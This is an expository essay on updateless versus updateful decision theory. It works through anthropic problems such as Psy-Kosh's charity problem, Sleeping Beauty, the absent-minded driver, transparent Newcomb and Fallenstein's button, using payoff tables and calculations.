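The derivation requires P(X) to be positive. If P(X) is zero, the posterior weight P(w) / P(X) is zero divided by zero. The ex ante calculation is still well defined, but the agent's action after X adds nothing to it.

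Dai's urn holds only five red balls, so no order of the balls contains six reds in a row. A policy's average score therefore doesn't depend on what it predicts after six reds, and otherwise optimal policies tie for best whether that prediction is 0, 1/2 or 0.99. If the agent somehow saw six reds, its output would depend on how it broke the tie, just when it had good evidence that its description of the urn was wrong.

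Formal models usually exclude these cases at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein, like Battigalli, assume that every chance move has a positive probability. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues delete every ending that chance reaches with probability zero, because this changes no expected payoff. The deletion is harmless when calculating the value of the best policy, but it gives no guidance to an agent that finds itself at one of the deleted points.

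A history can also have zero probability because of your own policy. If your policy is never to enter a casino, then the action it specifies at the roulette table can't affect the outcome. Battigalli suggests reading that part of the policy as what you expect you would do if you departed from the plan. If you have perfect recall, a natural way to choose that action is to calculate the odds as though you had taken the actions that lead to the table. This method doesn't help with six reds, because no action leads to that history.

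The ex ante criterion does determine what the agent should predict after six reds if a predictor is involved. Suppose an examiner who can read the agent's code pays it a large bonus if it would predict 1/2 after six reds. The examiner exists in worlds with positive weight, so the best policy now includes that prediction. Bayes' rule still gives the agent no posterior.

Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* discusses two alternatives to standard probability theory that bear on this problem. One uses infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If six reds has an infinitesimal probability, the derivation works again, and the best policy has to respond sensibly to six reds. The other takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, so they can exist even when the condition has probability zero. An updateful agent could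 then have a definite preference after six reds, but a UDT agent would still be indifferent, because its prior-weighted sum would give the worlds with six reds no weight.

A more ordinary remedy is to give some weight to the possibility that the description of the urn is wrong. Suppose the prior gives 0.999 to Dai's urn and 0.001 to an urn with ten red balls. After five reds, the best prediction for the probability that the next ball is red is about 0.20 instead of 0, and after six reds it is 1. But this works only for alternatives the designer thought to include.

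An agent could also violate Bayes' rule by adopting a new model once the evidence has discredited its old one. Weinstein (2012) finds that a decision maker who rarely does this is still approximately dynamically consistent. Such a person is open to only a small Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The derivation supports this, because a bad action after X lowers the policy's ex ante value by P(X) times the posterior loss. If X has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a mistake that costs $1,000 when X occurs lowers that value by a tenth of a cent.

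## Worlds that contain several copies of the agent

The proof that UDT agrees with updating assumed that each matching world contains one instance with the agent's history. Philosophers disagree about whether a world with nine such instances should count nine times as much as a world with one. The number of instances can also change how much is at stake in a world, so it is easy to count that number twice, once in the world's weight and again in its stakes.

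### Ten people and a coin

The LessWrong commenter Psy-Kosh found a problem in which this difficulty arises without any copying. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a later post on the forum, gives this version. Ten people who all want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. One person at random becomes a decider if the coin lands heads, and nine people do if it lands tails. The organizer tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many other deciders there are, and then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay".

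- If all the deciders say "nay", the charity gets $700, however the coin landed.
- If they all say "yea", it gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails.
- If they disagree, it gets nothing.

Before the toss, a shared plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, which is less than the $700 from "nay", so the group should plan to say "nay". If you then learn that you are a decider, your probability for tails rises to 0.9, because you had a 9 in 10 chance of being a decider on tails and only a 1 in 10 chance on heads. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can reason this way, and if they all do, the charity gets only $550 on average.

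The 90 per cent is correct. Suppose an outsider picks one of the ten doors before the toss, looks behind it afterwards, and then answers for the whole group. If the person there is a decider, "yea" is worth $910. If the person is not a decider, the coin probably landed heads, "yea" is worth $190, and the outsider should say "nay". Each case comes up half the time, so this policy is worth $805, which is better than always saying "nay". The outsider can use the information because the same person answers in both cases.

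The deciders can't do this. When you are not a decider, somebody else answers, and that person has just gone through the same reasoning as you. From your point of view there are four kinds of world:

| Coin | Your role | Prior weight | If deciders say "yea" | If deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | decider | 0.45 | $1,000 | $700 |
| heads | decider | 0.05 | $100 | $700 |
| tails | not a decider | 0.05 | $1,000 | $700 |
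| heads | not a decider | 0.45 | $100 | $700 |

The worlds in the last two rows don't match what you have learned, but they are dependent worlds, because the deciders there will give whatever answer your reasoning leads to. With all four rows, "yea" is worth $550. If you drop the last two and rescale the weights of the others, you get $910, because most of the dropped weight belongs to worlds where a lone decider says "yea" and the charity gets only $100.

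You can also keep the update and correct the payoffs. In the $910 calculation, each decider takes full credit for a joint result, so on tails nine people each count the same $1,000 donation as their own doing. A commenter on the post suggested dividing the money equally among the deciders, who then pass it on to the charity. For a decider, "yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Multiplying by five, the average number of deciders, gives back $550 and $700. The correction is exact because learning that you are a decider multiplies the weight of tails relative to heads by nine, and dividing the credit by nine on tails cancels that factor.

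The $910 argument also depends on the other deciders answering as you do. An EDT agent can take its own answer as evidence of theirs, but a CDT agent treats their answers as fixed. If it expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70, because a lone "nay" forfeits the money unless there are no other deciders. If it expects them to say "nay", then "yea" is worth $10 and "nay" $700. So a group of CDT agents could settle on either answer, depending on what they expect each other to say.

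### Two rules for weighing worlds with copies

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for what to believe when you could be any of several instances. Let N_w be the number of instances in world w with exactly your observation history.

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you give each world a weight proportional to

P(w) · N_w.

A world with nine instances of your history therefore gets nine times the weight of an equally likely world with one.

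Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as though you were a random member of some group of observers in your world, which philosophers call the reference class. If R_w is the number of members that world w contains, the weight is proportional to

P(w) · N_w / R_w.

The result depends on which instances belong to the reference class. The narrowest choice includes only instances with exactly your history. Then R_w equals N_w, every matching world keeps its prior weight relative to the others, and the number of copies makes no difference.

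For example, suppose someone flips a fair coin. On heads, they create one copy of you, in a green room. On tails, they create ten, one in a green room and nine in red rooms. You see green. Under SIA, heads and tails stay equally likely, because each world has one copy that sees green. SSA with the narrowest reference class gives the same answer. But if the reference class includes all the copies, the tails world counts only a tenth as much, because only one of its ten copies sees green. The probability of heads is then 10/11.

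A UDT agent doesn't use either rule. It keeps the prior weights, and the copies enter only through U(w, f), the utility of the whole world. Suppose that each instance of the agent makes the same bet, which pays x_w in world w, and that the agent cares about the total winnings of all its instances. The policy of accepting the bet is then worth

Σ_w P(w) · N_w · x_w.

An agent that uses SIA and considers only its own bet computes the same sum, divided by the expected number of instances, so it accepts the same bets. If all the instances instead share a single payoff x_w, as in Psy-Kosh's problem, the UDT agent's sum is Σ P(w) · x_w. SSA with the narrowest reference class then gives the same choice. In either case, the number of copies should enter the calculation at most once. Anthropic decision theory, which applies the updateless approach to problems like these, also uses neither SIA nor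 SSA.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that combines SIA with EDT can count its copies twice, once in its probabilities and again in its payoffs, even when every world contains the same number of copies.

Suppose you think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false. You check it with a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, at random, and it displays "true". Somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You should refuse, because you should be only 99 per cent confident that the statement is true. Now suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you face the same situation, each with a calculator, and you care about their total winnings. Only copies whose calculator displays "true" can take the bet.

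If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true". If it is false, 0.01N copies do. An EDT agent that first updates to 99 per cent, and then treats its choice as deciding for every copy that sees "true", values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N.

It therefore accepts. With the prior weights, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.51N.

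The updating EDT agent has mistakenly counted the calculator's display twice in favour of the "true" world. The display raised that world's probability from 0.5 to 0.99, and it also determined how many copies win or lose there. Let L be the most that the agent would risk to win $1. The agent breaks even when 0.99² = 0.01² × L, so L is $9,801, which corresponds to a confidence of 9,801/9,802, or about 99.99 per cent. If it counted the evidence once, it would break even when 0.99 = 0.01 × L, so L would be $99 and its confidence would be 99 per cent.

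You can remove either of the two counts. If you keep the prior weights and add up the results for all the copies, the bet is worth about −$4.51N, as above. If you update and consider only your own winnings, it is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. The two figures differ only by a factor of 0.5N, the expected number of copies that see "true". One argument for removing the update is that the usual reasons for updating concern how an agent should bet. An EDT agent that adds up the results for its copies already bets that way, so it doesn't also need to adjust its beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for keeping the update instead, because the rules for updating have their own epistemic justification.

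SSA with the narrowest reference class also avoids the double count here. In a large enough universe, some copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so seeing "true" rules out neither world, and each keeps its weight of 0.5. An EDT agent with those beliefs refuses the bet.

The result also depends on which copies the agent's choice is evidence about. Suppose that copies who see "false" can bet on "false" on the same terms, and you take your choice as evidence about theirs too. Then, whether or not the statement is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N. Your probability for the statement no longer matters, and you refuse the bet.

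An agent that can create copies of itself can exploit its own double counting. Suppose you care only about how much a charity receives, and you can either donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. You can also plan to make 1,000 copies of yourself if you win, all in the same state of mind you are in now. Under SIA, the winning world then has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and the losing world a weight of 0.99. An EDT agent with these weights values the ticket at $100 × 10.01/11, or about $91, although it is worth only $1 ex ante. The copies add nothing to the donation, but planning to make them raises the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. A UDT agent donates the $10.

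### Sleeping Beauty

The copies in the calculator problem exist at the same time, but in the Sleeping Beauty problem they are one person at different times. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

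The heads world contains one instance with her waking history and the tails world contains two. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA with the narrowest reference class. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) traces the debate between "thirders" and "halfers" to Adam Elga and David Lewis. Elga argued that Beauty should treat the two tails wakings as equally likely. He added that if she learned it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal credence, since the researchers could wait until after that waking to toss the coin. Each of the three possible wakings must then have a credence of 1/3. Lewis replied that Beauty already knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing new when she does, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

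Briggs tests these credences with Dutch books, or sure-loss bets, which an agent accepts one at a time. Each includes a small bonus to make it attractive. With a bonus of $1, Briggs's own set is:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| at each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| total | −$2 | −$2 |

On tails, Beauty makes the waking bet twice and wins $12, which doesn't cover her Sunday loss. On Sunday the first bet is worth $1.50 by itself, so she accepts it whichever theory she follows. The agents differ in what they do on waking:

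- *EDT with credence 1/3.* Accepting is evidence that she also accepts at any other waking, so she counts $12 on tails. The bet is worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 ≈ $1.67. She accepts it and loses $2 for certain.
- *CDT with credence 1/3.* Her choice doesn't cause her to accept at another waking, so she counts only $6. The bet is worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $6 ≈ −$2.33, and she refuses.
- *EDT with credence 1/2.* She counts $12 on tails but gives tails less weight. The bet is worth 1/2 × (−$19) + 1/2 × $12 = −$3.50, and she refuses.
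- *UDT.* The policy "accept on waking" also has an ex ante value of 1/2 × (−$19) + 1/2 × $12 = −$3.50. The best policy is to take the Sunday bet and refuse the waking bet.

Briggs gives the first agent's gain as three times the bonus, but it should be five thirds of the bonus. The correction doesn't change what the agent does.

CDT with credence 1/2 does badly against another set of bets, which Briggs takes from Christopher Hitchcock. With the same $1 bonus, the Sunday bet loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, and the waking bet wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. A CDT halfer values the waking bet at 1/2 × $11 − 1/2 × $9 = $1 and accepts. Her total is −$13 + $11 on heads and $16 − $18 on tails, so she loses $2 either way. An EDT halfer counts an $18 loss on tails and refuses, as does a UDT agent.

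A sure loss can reveal a flaw in Beauty's reasoning only if she knows how the bets work. Briggs rejects an earlier sure-loss argument against thirders, by Joseph Halpern, for this reason. Without the small bonuses, the argument's Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and its later bet loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If the bookie offers the later bet only on Monday, a Beauty who knows this will realize it is Monday, raise her credence in heads to 1/2 and refuse. If the bookie offers it at every waking, the later bets win her a total of $20 on tails, and she comes out $5 ahead. Hitchcock has the bookie go to sleep and wake up with Beauty, so that the bookie can't use information she lacks.

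Briggs also proves that CDT agents who use the thirder rule and EDT agents who use the halfer rule are safe from sure losses, as long as a bet affects nothing except its payoff and accepting it is not evidence about the coin. Both accept a bet exactly when Σ P(w) · N_w · x_w is positive. A CDT thirder includes N_w in her credences, and an EDT halfer includes it in her stakes. Each wins or loses the same total as an ordinary bettor who makes one bet per world with the stakes multiplied by N_w. An ordinary bettor who updates by Bayes' rule can't suffer a sure loss. A UDT agent is also safe, because refusing every bet would leave it with what it had, so a policy that loses money in every world can't be the best one.

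### When irrelevant details change the bets

Whether EDT with credence 1/2 is safe from sure-loss bets depends on what Beauty can infer from her choice about her other wakings. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) presents sure-loss bets that work against EDT agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires that a choice be evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information, as well as with exactly the same information.

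Suppose the researchers in Briggs's example also roll a die at each waking and show Beauty the result, which is independent of the coin, and she sees a four. The chance that she sees a four at some waking is 1/6 on heads and 11/36 on tails, because tails involves two rolls. Under the halfer rule, she keeps the worlds where someone with her history exists and rescales their probabilities, so her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 6/17, or about 0.35. Seeing any other number would have lowered it by the same amount.

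Now suppose she is offered Briggs's waking bet whatever the die shows. If she takes her choice after a four as evidence that she would choose the same after any number, she counts a gain of $12 on tails. The bet is worth (6 × (−$19) + 11 × $12)/17 ≈ $1.06, so she accepts and loses $2 for certain. If she takes her choice as evidence only about wakings where she sees a four, she counts an expected gain of about $6.55 on tails, because the other waking will usually show a different number. The bet is worth about −$2.47, so she refuses.

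Under the thirder rule, her credence in heads is 1/3 with or without the die. Briggs considers this stability an advantage, since irrelevant information can greatly change what the halfer rule recommends. The die doesn't affect a UDT agent's choice either. Accepting only after a four has an ex ante value of 1/2 × 1/6 × (−$19) + 1/2 × 2/6 × $6 ≈ −$0.58. Every other number gives the same value, so the best policy is to refuse each time.

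### Betting a share of one's wealth

All these bets are for fixed amounts, and the agents want as much money as possible on average. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) argues that this is a poor goal for a Beauty who repeats the experiment many times and carries her wealth from one run to the next. Suppose that on Sunday and at each waking she can bet any share of her wealth on either side of the coin, at even odds. To maximize her expected wealth after one run, she should always bet everything on tails. She then ends the run with eight times her money if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, so she will eventually go bankrupt if she keeps playing.

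She can instead maximize her long-run rate of growth, which means maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth. Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion. She shouldn't bet on Sunday, when even odds on a fair coin offer no advantage. If she bets a share b on tails at each waking, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − b on heads and by (1 + b)² on tails. From Sunday's point of view, she should choose the b that maximizes

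1/2 · log(1 − b) + 1/2 · 2 · log(1 + b).

If she wakes with credence 1/3 in heads and considers only the current bet, she should maximize

1/3 · log(1 − b) + 2/3 · log(1 + b).

The second expression is two thirds of the first, so both are highest at b = 1/3. She then has 2/3 of her money after heads and 16/9 of it after tails, so her money typically grows by about 8.9 per cent per run.

Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her expected log wealth can't suffer a sure loss, but that a halfer can. For example, a halfer would accept a Sunday bet that multiplies her wealth by 0.657 on heads and 2 on tails, and a bet at each waking that multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and 0.677 on tails, because each looks favorable on its own. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so she ends up losing about 1.5 per cent on heads and 8 per cent on tails.

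This halfer judges each waking bet by itself, as in CDT. If she used EDT and counted both tails wakings, she would maximize the first expression and bet 1/3 of her wealth each time, like the thirder. An EDT thirder would count the second tails waking twice and bet 3/5. Her money would still grow, but by only about 1.2 per cent per run. So replacing money with its logarithm doesn't change which pairings of belief and decision theory work.

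### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's number of wakings depends only on the coin, but in Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem, the number of times the agent faces the decision depends on what he does. A driver on his way home reaches up to two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. Berker and colleagues say that a problem such as this one has absentmindedness, because a player can enter the same information set more than once in a single run.

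The driver has only one history to plan for, so his policy is a single probability p of continuing. Its ex ante value is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving gives him 0, and always continuing gives him 1.

Suppose he follows the best policy and finds himself at an exit. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two thirds of the time, so under SIA he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. If he uses CDT, he holds his behavior at any other exit fixed. Leaving now has an expected value of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two options are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the policy.

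Other pairings can give him a reason. With the narrowest reference class, his probability of being at the first exit is 2/3. A CDT driver then values continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would rather continue for certain. Suppose instead that he keeps the SIA probabilities, as an EDT driver might, but treats his choice of p as applying at both exits. He then maximizes

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p),

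which is highest at p = 1/3. That policy has an ex ante value of only 1. If he keeps revising his beliefs and his policy in this way, the only value of p that he has no reason to change is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. He has counted the second exit once as a place where he might be and again as a result of what he does at the first.

An EDT driver with the narrowest reference class does better. He reaches the first exit in every possible world, so arriving at an exit rules out none of them, and he maximizes 4p − 3p².

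### Which pairings can reach the best policy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, report a general result they credit to Piccione and Rubinstein. If outcomes depend on the agent's choice only through exact copies of the agent, the best ex ante policy is always compatible with CDT and thirder beliefs. A CDT agent with those beliefs that expects to follow the best policy never has a reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues also study whether this result extends to predictors if the agent treats them as simulated copies.

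The result depends on the agent being able to randomize. If the absent-minded driver can't, always continuing is his best policy, with a value of 1. But for a CDT driver, neither always continuing nor always leaving is stable. If he expects to continue, he gives equal probability to each exit, so leaving seems to be worth 2. If he expects to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit, and continuing seems to be worth 4.

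Compatibility also doesn't mean that the agent will find the best policy. Berker and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with finding that every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. In an EDT equilibrium, the agent can't raise the policy's ex ante value by changing its response to one history every time that history occurs. In a CDT equilibrium, a thirder expects no gain from changing its response on just one occasion. Some policies meet one or both equilibrium conditions without being optimal.

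A CDT agent can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. For example, if the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 10 for driving past both, the best policy is to continue. But a CDT driver who expects to leave at every exit believes that he is at the first one, and that if he continues he will leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves and gets 1. An EDT driver compares policies that cover both exits, so he continues. When a single agent has only one information set, every EDT equilibrium is optimal.

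EDT agents can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium when there are several histories. In the earlier problem where an agent's choices after heads and tails must match, choosing $10 after both is an EDT equilibrium because changing only one choice loses everything, even though choosing $20 after both is better.

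## When the choice affects which worlds match the observations

To update on an observation, you need to know which worlds it rules out. In the umbrella and urn examples, you could work this out before thinking about what to do. You can't when a predictor decides what you see, because a world may match your history under one policy but not another.

The policy formula already allows for this, since U(w, f) lets the same world run differently under different policies. World w fixes everything your policy doesn't settle, such as whether the predictor makes a mistake. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) describes a simplified version of UDT that works this way. A commenter there pointed out that it seems to assume all coin tosses happen before any action. One way around this is to let each world specify how every coin would land, including any coin tossed only if the agent acts in a certain way.

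### A transparent box

Philosophers call the example of the two open boxes from the beginning the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The second box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 in the first box when you saw the second one full. We will assume the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

Because you can see inside the boxes, you can respond one way to a full box and another way to an empty one. This gives you four policies to compare instead of two, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes.

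| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take only that box | take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| take only that box | take only that box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| take both | take only that box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The agent's choice when the second box is empty hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write q for the probability that the agent takes both boxes in that case. Leaving the $1,000 when the second box is full is worth $990,000 + $10q, and taking it is worth $10,010 + $990q. (The paper misprints the $10,010.) Leaving it is therefore better by at least $979,010 for any value of q.

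If you see a full box and treat its contents as settled, taking both boxes gives you $1,001,000 and leaving the thousand gives you $1,000,000. This is consistent with the table because the probability of seeing a full box depends on your policy: it is 0.99 if you would leave the thousand and 0.01 if you would take it. The full box contributes 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to the value of the first policy and 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 to the value of the second. In the proof that UDT agrees with updating, you could divide out the probability of the observation because it was the same for every action. Here it depends on the action, and dividing it out removes almost the whole case for leaving the thousand.

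Your policy also changes which world matches your observations. You see the million in the box only in the world where the predictor is right if you would leave the $1,000, and only in the world where it is wrong if you would take it. Since there is no world where you see the million under both policies, the extra $1,000 comes from comparing your winnings in two different worlds.

Whether an updateful agent takes both boxes depends on how it uses the observation. The updateful version of functional decision theory that MacDermott and colleagues describe keeps the box full whichever choice it considers, so it takes both. An agent could instead treat the full box only as evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake, and then work out what the box would have held under each choice:

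- If the agent expects to leave the thousand, the full box indicates that the predictor was right. A correct prediction that it would take both would have left the box empty, so it leaves the thousand.
- If the agent expects to take both, the full box indicates that the predictor was wrong. The same mistake about an agent who would leave the thousand would have left the box empty, so it takes both.

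With these stakes, such an agent leaves the thousand if, before seeing the box, it thought there was more than about a 1 per cent chance that it would. A UDT agent leaves the thousand regardless of what it had expected to do.

### Answers to situations that never arise

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* assumes a perfect predictor. Before the agent sees the boxes, the policy of leaving the thousand is then worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking it is worth $1,000. Nobody wins $1,001,000, because anyone who would take both boxes finds the second one empty. Under the policy of taking both, a full box has probability zero, but the policy must still specify what the agent would do on seeing one, because the predictor uses that choice to decide whether to fill the box.

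The post also moves away from an earlier suggestion that the agent should forget having seen the full box. A UDT agent doesn't have to forget anything, since it needs that observation to look up its action.

If you read the problem as stipulating that the full box is really there, which is a natural reading, you might as well take the extra thousand. UDT treats the problem as a question about how you would respond to a certain input, where your answer helps determine whether you ever receive that input. People who read the problem in these different ways can easily misunderstand each other.

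A person who never sees a full box can still have a response to one. A function that nobody calls doesn't return anything, but its code determines what it would return, and someone can work that out without running it. For example, a program that plays a repeated game by tit for tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose you show it a forged record in which it defected a hundred times in a row against an opponent who always cooperated. No real game could have gone like that, but anyone who reads the code can tell that the program will now cooperate.

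The case where you see the full box and intend to take both boxes is less clear. If the predictor is perfect, you can't see the million and then also take the thousand, so either you will change your mind or something you believe about the situation is false.

The exact wording of the prediction also matters. In some versions, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects you to take only that box after seeing what is inside. Suppose your policy is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. Then any prediction the predictor acts on will be wrong, however good it is at predicting. If your policy is instead to take only the second box if it is full and both if it is empty, either prediction will come true, and the predictor needs some other reason to choose between them.

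MacDermott and colleagues note that the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham avoids the problem by forbidding policies that would falsify the prediction. They prefer a predictor that forecasts your response to one particular observation, as in the version above. More generally, they say that a prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on the act. If the prediction depends on the act, and the act depends on seeing the prediction's result, the causal graph contains a loop. Basing the prediction on the rule avoids this loop because the rule is fixed before the agent sees anything.

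According to Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories*, these theories suit problems where your payoff can depend on how you would behave given any input. An updateful version of timeless decision theory suits only problems where your payoff depends on how you behave given the input you actually receive.

### The button

Updating makes the agent ignore a benefit of its policy in the transparent box problem, but it can also make an agent see a benefit that isn't there. Fallenstein showed this in 2014 with a problem in which pressing a button brings terrible harm to you and your friends. The version here uses a small personal loss instead, which is enough to show the same effect.

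Omega put you into suspension long ago and has now woken you up. In the meantime, humanity either survived or perished, each with prior probability one half. Omega also predicted whether you would press a certain button if you had it, and its predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time. It gives you the button if humanity survived and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity perished and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, it wakes you without the button. Humanity's survival adds 1,000 to your utility. Pressing the button subtracts 1 and does nothing else.

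You now have the button. The possible worlds are:

| World | Prior weight | If you would press | If you would refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| humanity survived, prediction right | 0.495 | button, 999 | no button, 1,000 |
| humanity survived, prediction wrong | 0.005 | no button, 1,000 | button, 1,000 |
| humanity perished, prediction right | 0.495 | no button, 0 | button, 0 |
| humanity perished, prediction wrong | 0.005 | button, −1 | no button, 0 |

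If you evaluate each policy using only the worlds in which it would leave you holding the button, you will press. If you would press, humanity survived in 99 per cent of those worlds by weight, so pressing seems to be worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989. If you would refrain, humanity survived in only 1 per cent, so refraining seems to be worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

UDT adds up each whole column using the prior weights. Pressing is worth 499.5 and refraining is worth 500, so you refrain.

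Pressing saves nobody, because humanity's fate in each row of the table is the same whatever your policy is. Your policy only affects which worlds you get the button in. If you would press, you usually get it in worlds where humanity survived, and if you would refrain, you usually get it in worlds where humanity perished. The calculation with updating leaves out the worlds where you don't have the button. Including them adds 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 to the value of pressing and 0.495 × 1,000 = 495 to the value of refraining. The full totals are then 0.5 × 989 + 5 = 499.5 for pressing and 0.5 × 10 + 495 = 500 for refraining.

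Refraining is still uncomfortable, because if you are the kind of person who refrains, having the button means that humanity has almost certainly perished. But if you were the kind who presses, humanity would have perished just as often, and you would usually have woken up without a button.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case called XOR blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and you would pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and you would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, since paying would prove that its house has no termites. But if the prior probability of termites is p, someone who would pay has termites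 just as often as someone who would refuse, and also loses $1,000 × (1 − p) on average.

A CDT agent doesn't press the button, for the same reason it refuses to pay the blackmailer. After updating, it treats humanity's fate as something it can't affect, so it would only lose 1 by pressing. The button case is therefore a problem for agents that update and also treat their choice as evidence about what has already happened, but not for every agent that updates.

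### Two rules for updating

Fallenstein considered two general rules for updating when the agent's policy can affect whether it makes the observation. Let m(w, f) be 1 if world w contains an instance of the agent with the given history when the agent follows policy f, and 0 otherwise.

The *naive rule* is to choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · m(w, f) · U(w, f) / Σ_w P(w) · m(w, f).

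This is expected utility after a Bayesian update, with a separate update for each policy. This rule gave 989 and 10 above.

The *zero-value rule* is to choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · m(w, f) · U(w, f).

This rule keeps the prior weights but assigns zero utility to every world without your present history. It treats updating as a kind of indifference to what happens in those other worlds, without ruling them out.

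A commenter on *SUDT* had suggested such indifference in response to a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and you must choose between H, which saves humanity, and T, which destroys it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity if it predicted you would choose T and destroyed it if it predicted you would choose H. If survival is worth 1 and destruction 0, then before the toss T is worth 0.999 and H is worth 0.001. The commenter thought that someone who doesn't care about worlds they are not in should still choose H. Fallenstein agreed, because UDT takes an agent's values as given. In this problem, replacing the utility of all the tails worlds with a constant leads to the same choice as updating on heads.

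The naive and zero-value rules always agree when Σ P(w) · m(w, f), the probability of having your history, is the same for every policy, because the naive rule then divides every score by the same number. In the button case, each policy makes different worlds match, but the matching worlds have a total weight of 0.5 either way. The zero-value scores are therefore half the naive ones, and both rules tell you to press. With the transparent box, the total weight is 0.99 or 0.01, and the rules disagree:

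| Rule | Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes | Press | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 989 | 10 |
| zero-value | 990,000 | 10,010 | 494.5 | 5 |
| UDT | 990,010 | 11,000 | 499.5 | 500 |

The zero-value rule recommends leaving the thousand, as UDT does, but only because of where zero falls on the utility scale. Subtracting 1,000,000 from every utility shouldn't change the recommendation, because the utilities still represent the same preferences. But leaving the thousand now scores 0.99 × 0 = 0 and taking both scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the rule recommends taking both. UDT's scores all fall by 1,000,000 because its weights always add up to 1, and the naive rule's scores fall by the same amount. Under the zero-value rule, the score for leaving the thousand falls by 990,000, while the score for taking both falls by only 10,000.

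Fallenstein's example is an agent that Omega creates only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. Under the zero-value rule, the agent presses if the world that contains it has a utility above zero. It therefore presses if that utility is 5, but not if you subtract 10 from every utility. UDT compares the utilities of the worlds with and without the agent, and the subtraction doesn't change the difference between them. If Omega predicts perfectly, the naive rule can't evaluate refraining, because it would have to divide zero by zero.

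So the zero-value rule has to assign a value to not existing, or to not having the button, which ordinary updating does not do. If you are indifferent to worlds without your present history, you can write that into your utility function, and under UDT you will press. But you would then have to be indifferent even to a version of yourself who was identical until five seconds ago and then didn't receive the button. Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences, and also argues that being an observer who does not physically exist would not be a reason to stop caring about the real world.

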